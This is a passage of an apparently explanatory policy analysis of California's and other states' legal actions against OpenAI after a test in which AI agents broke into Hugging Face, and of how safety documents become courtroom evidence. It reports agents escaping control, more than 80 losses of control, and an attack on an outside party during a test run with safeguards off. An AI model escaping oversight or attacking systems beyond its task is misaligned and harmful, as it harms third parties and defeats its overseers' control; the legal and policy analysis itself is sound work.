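Since SB 53's incident rules did not apply, state officials used more general powers. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Iowa Attorney General, who led the group, accused the company of downplaying the breach and being vague in public. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

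California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had already cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 after securing concessions, including a promise to prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). By early September 2026 he had opened a formal investigation into the break-in, and he issued a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

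Bonta sued on 16 November under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. Headwaters Wire reports that the state wants a court order against the company, the surrender of money it gained, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The $2,500 penalty is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, but the total depends on how many violations a court finds.

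The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. He says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, a state official with legal powers received much less than METR, which OpenAI had invited in and given more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI probably shared more with METR because METR had accepted a narrow scope and OpenAI's right to redact, and could not sue.

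*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. OpenAI defended itself more fully in the August report, where it called the agents' actions unintended and wrote that the break-in had not affected its customers' data. It also wrote that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. That should reassure customers, but it may help the state's case. OpenAI had good reason to turn off safeguards that would have blocked the model during a test of its abilities, but less reason to test without a system that could recognise an attack and alert someone.

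The court has not yet decided whether any of this broke the law. Even if nobody intended the attack, as OpenAI says, Bonta could be right that the company should have foreseen it.

### Safety documents as evidence

Much of California's case relies on OpenAI's own statements. The California Attorney General cites nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence that it understood the danger, and alleges that its assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. The figure of more than 80 losses of control also came from OpenAI, which gave it to a regulator who included it in a public complaint.

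A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should warn less, promise less and keep fewer written records. Staff might discuss their doubts aloud instead of writing them down, or send them only to lawyers in the hope of keeping them out of court. Safety would suffer, because engineers need written records to learn from earlier failures, and external reviewers can't examine conversations that nobody recorded. Kolt and colleagues had the same worry about duties to disclose test results.

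The counterargument is that a warning does the most damage in court when the company ignored it. In June, before the break-in, Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that the company had ignored and suppressed internal safety warnings, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI itself published both the alert of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue, and it denies neither. If the on-call team had stopped the test and recorded its reasons, that record would now be some of OpenAI's best evidence that it took care. Under this kind of liability, a company therefore benefits from acting on its safety documents.

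Keeping no records would not have protected OpenAI either. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, so failing to notice the escape is part of the accusation. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack whether or not OpenAI kept any. SB 53 and the EU Code are also making it harder to legally keep no records, because they require developers to write some safety documents and keep them for years.

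This argument is convincing for specific warnings, such as an alert about one test, because staff can act on them and show that they did. It is weaker for general doubts. Suppose an employee writes in a safety case that the company's tests might be missing a dangerous ability, and nobody knows how to check. The company may be able to resolve the doubt only by halting the work, and if something later goes wrong, the sentence will look like an admission. The complaint already quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Safety cases are supposed to record such doubts, so fear of lawsuits could do the most harm there.

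Lawmakers could reduce that fear without excusing negligence. Kolt and colleagues suggested protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A narrow version would keep a company's report to a safety regulator out of court but still let the state use logs, emails and testimony about the same events. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that exemption does not prevent the state from using them in a lawsuit. After seeing what happened to the figure of 80, other developers may want protection from such use before they volunteer figures of their own.

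A judge may have to decide how much OpenAI must disclose. The court could order the company to hand over the incident records it has refused to give Bonta. It would then have to decide which of them the public may read.
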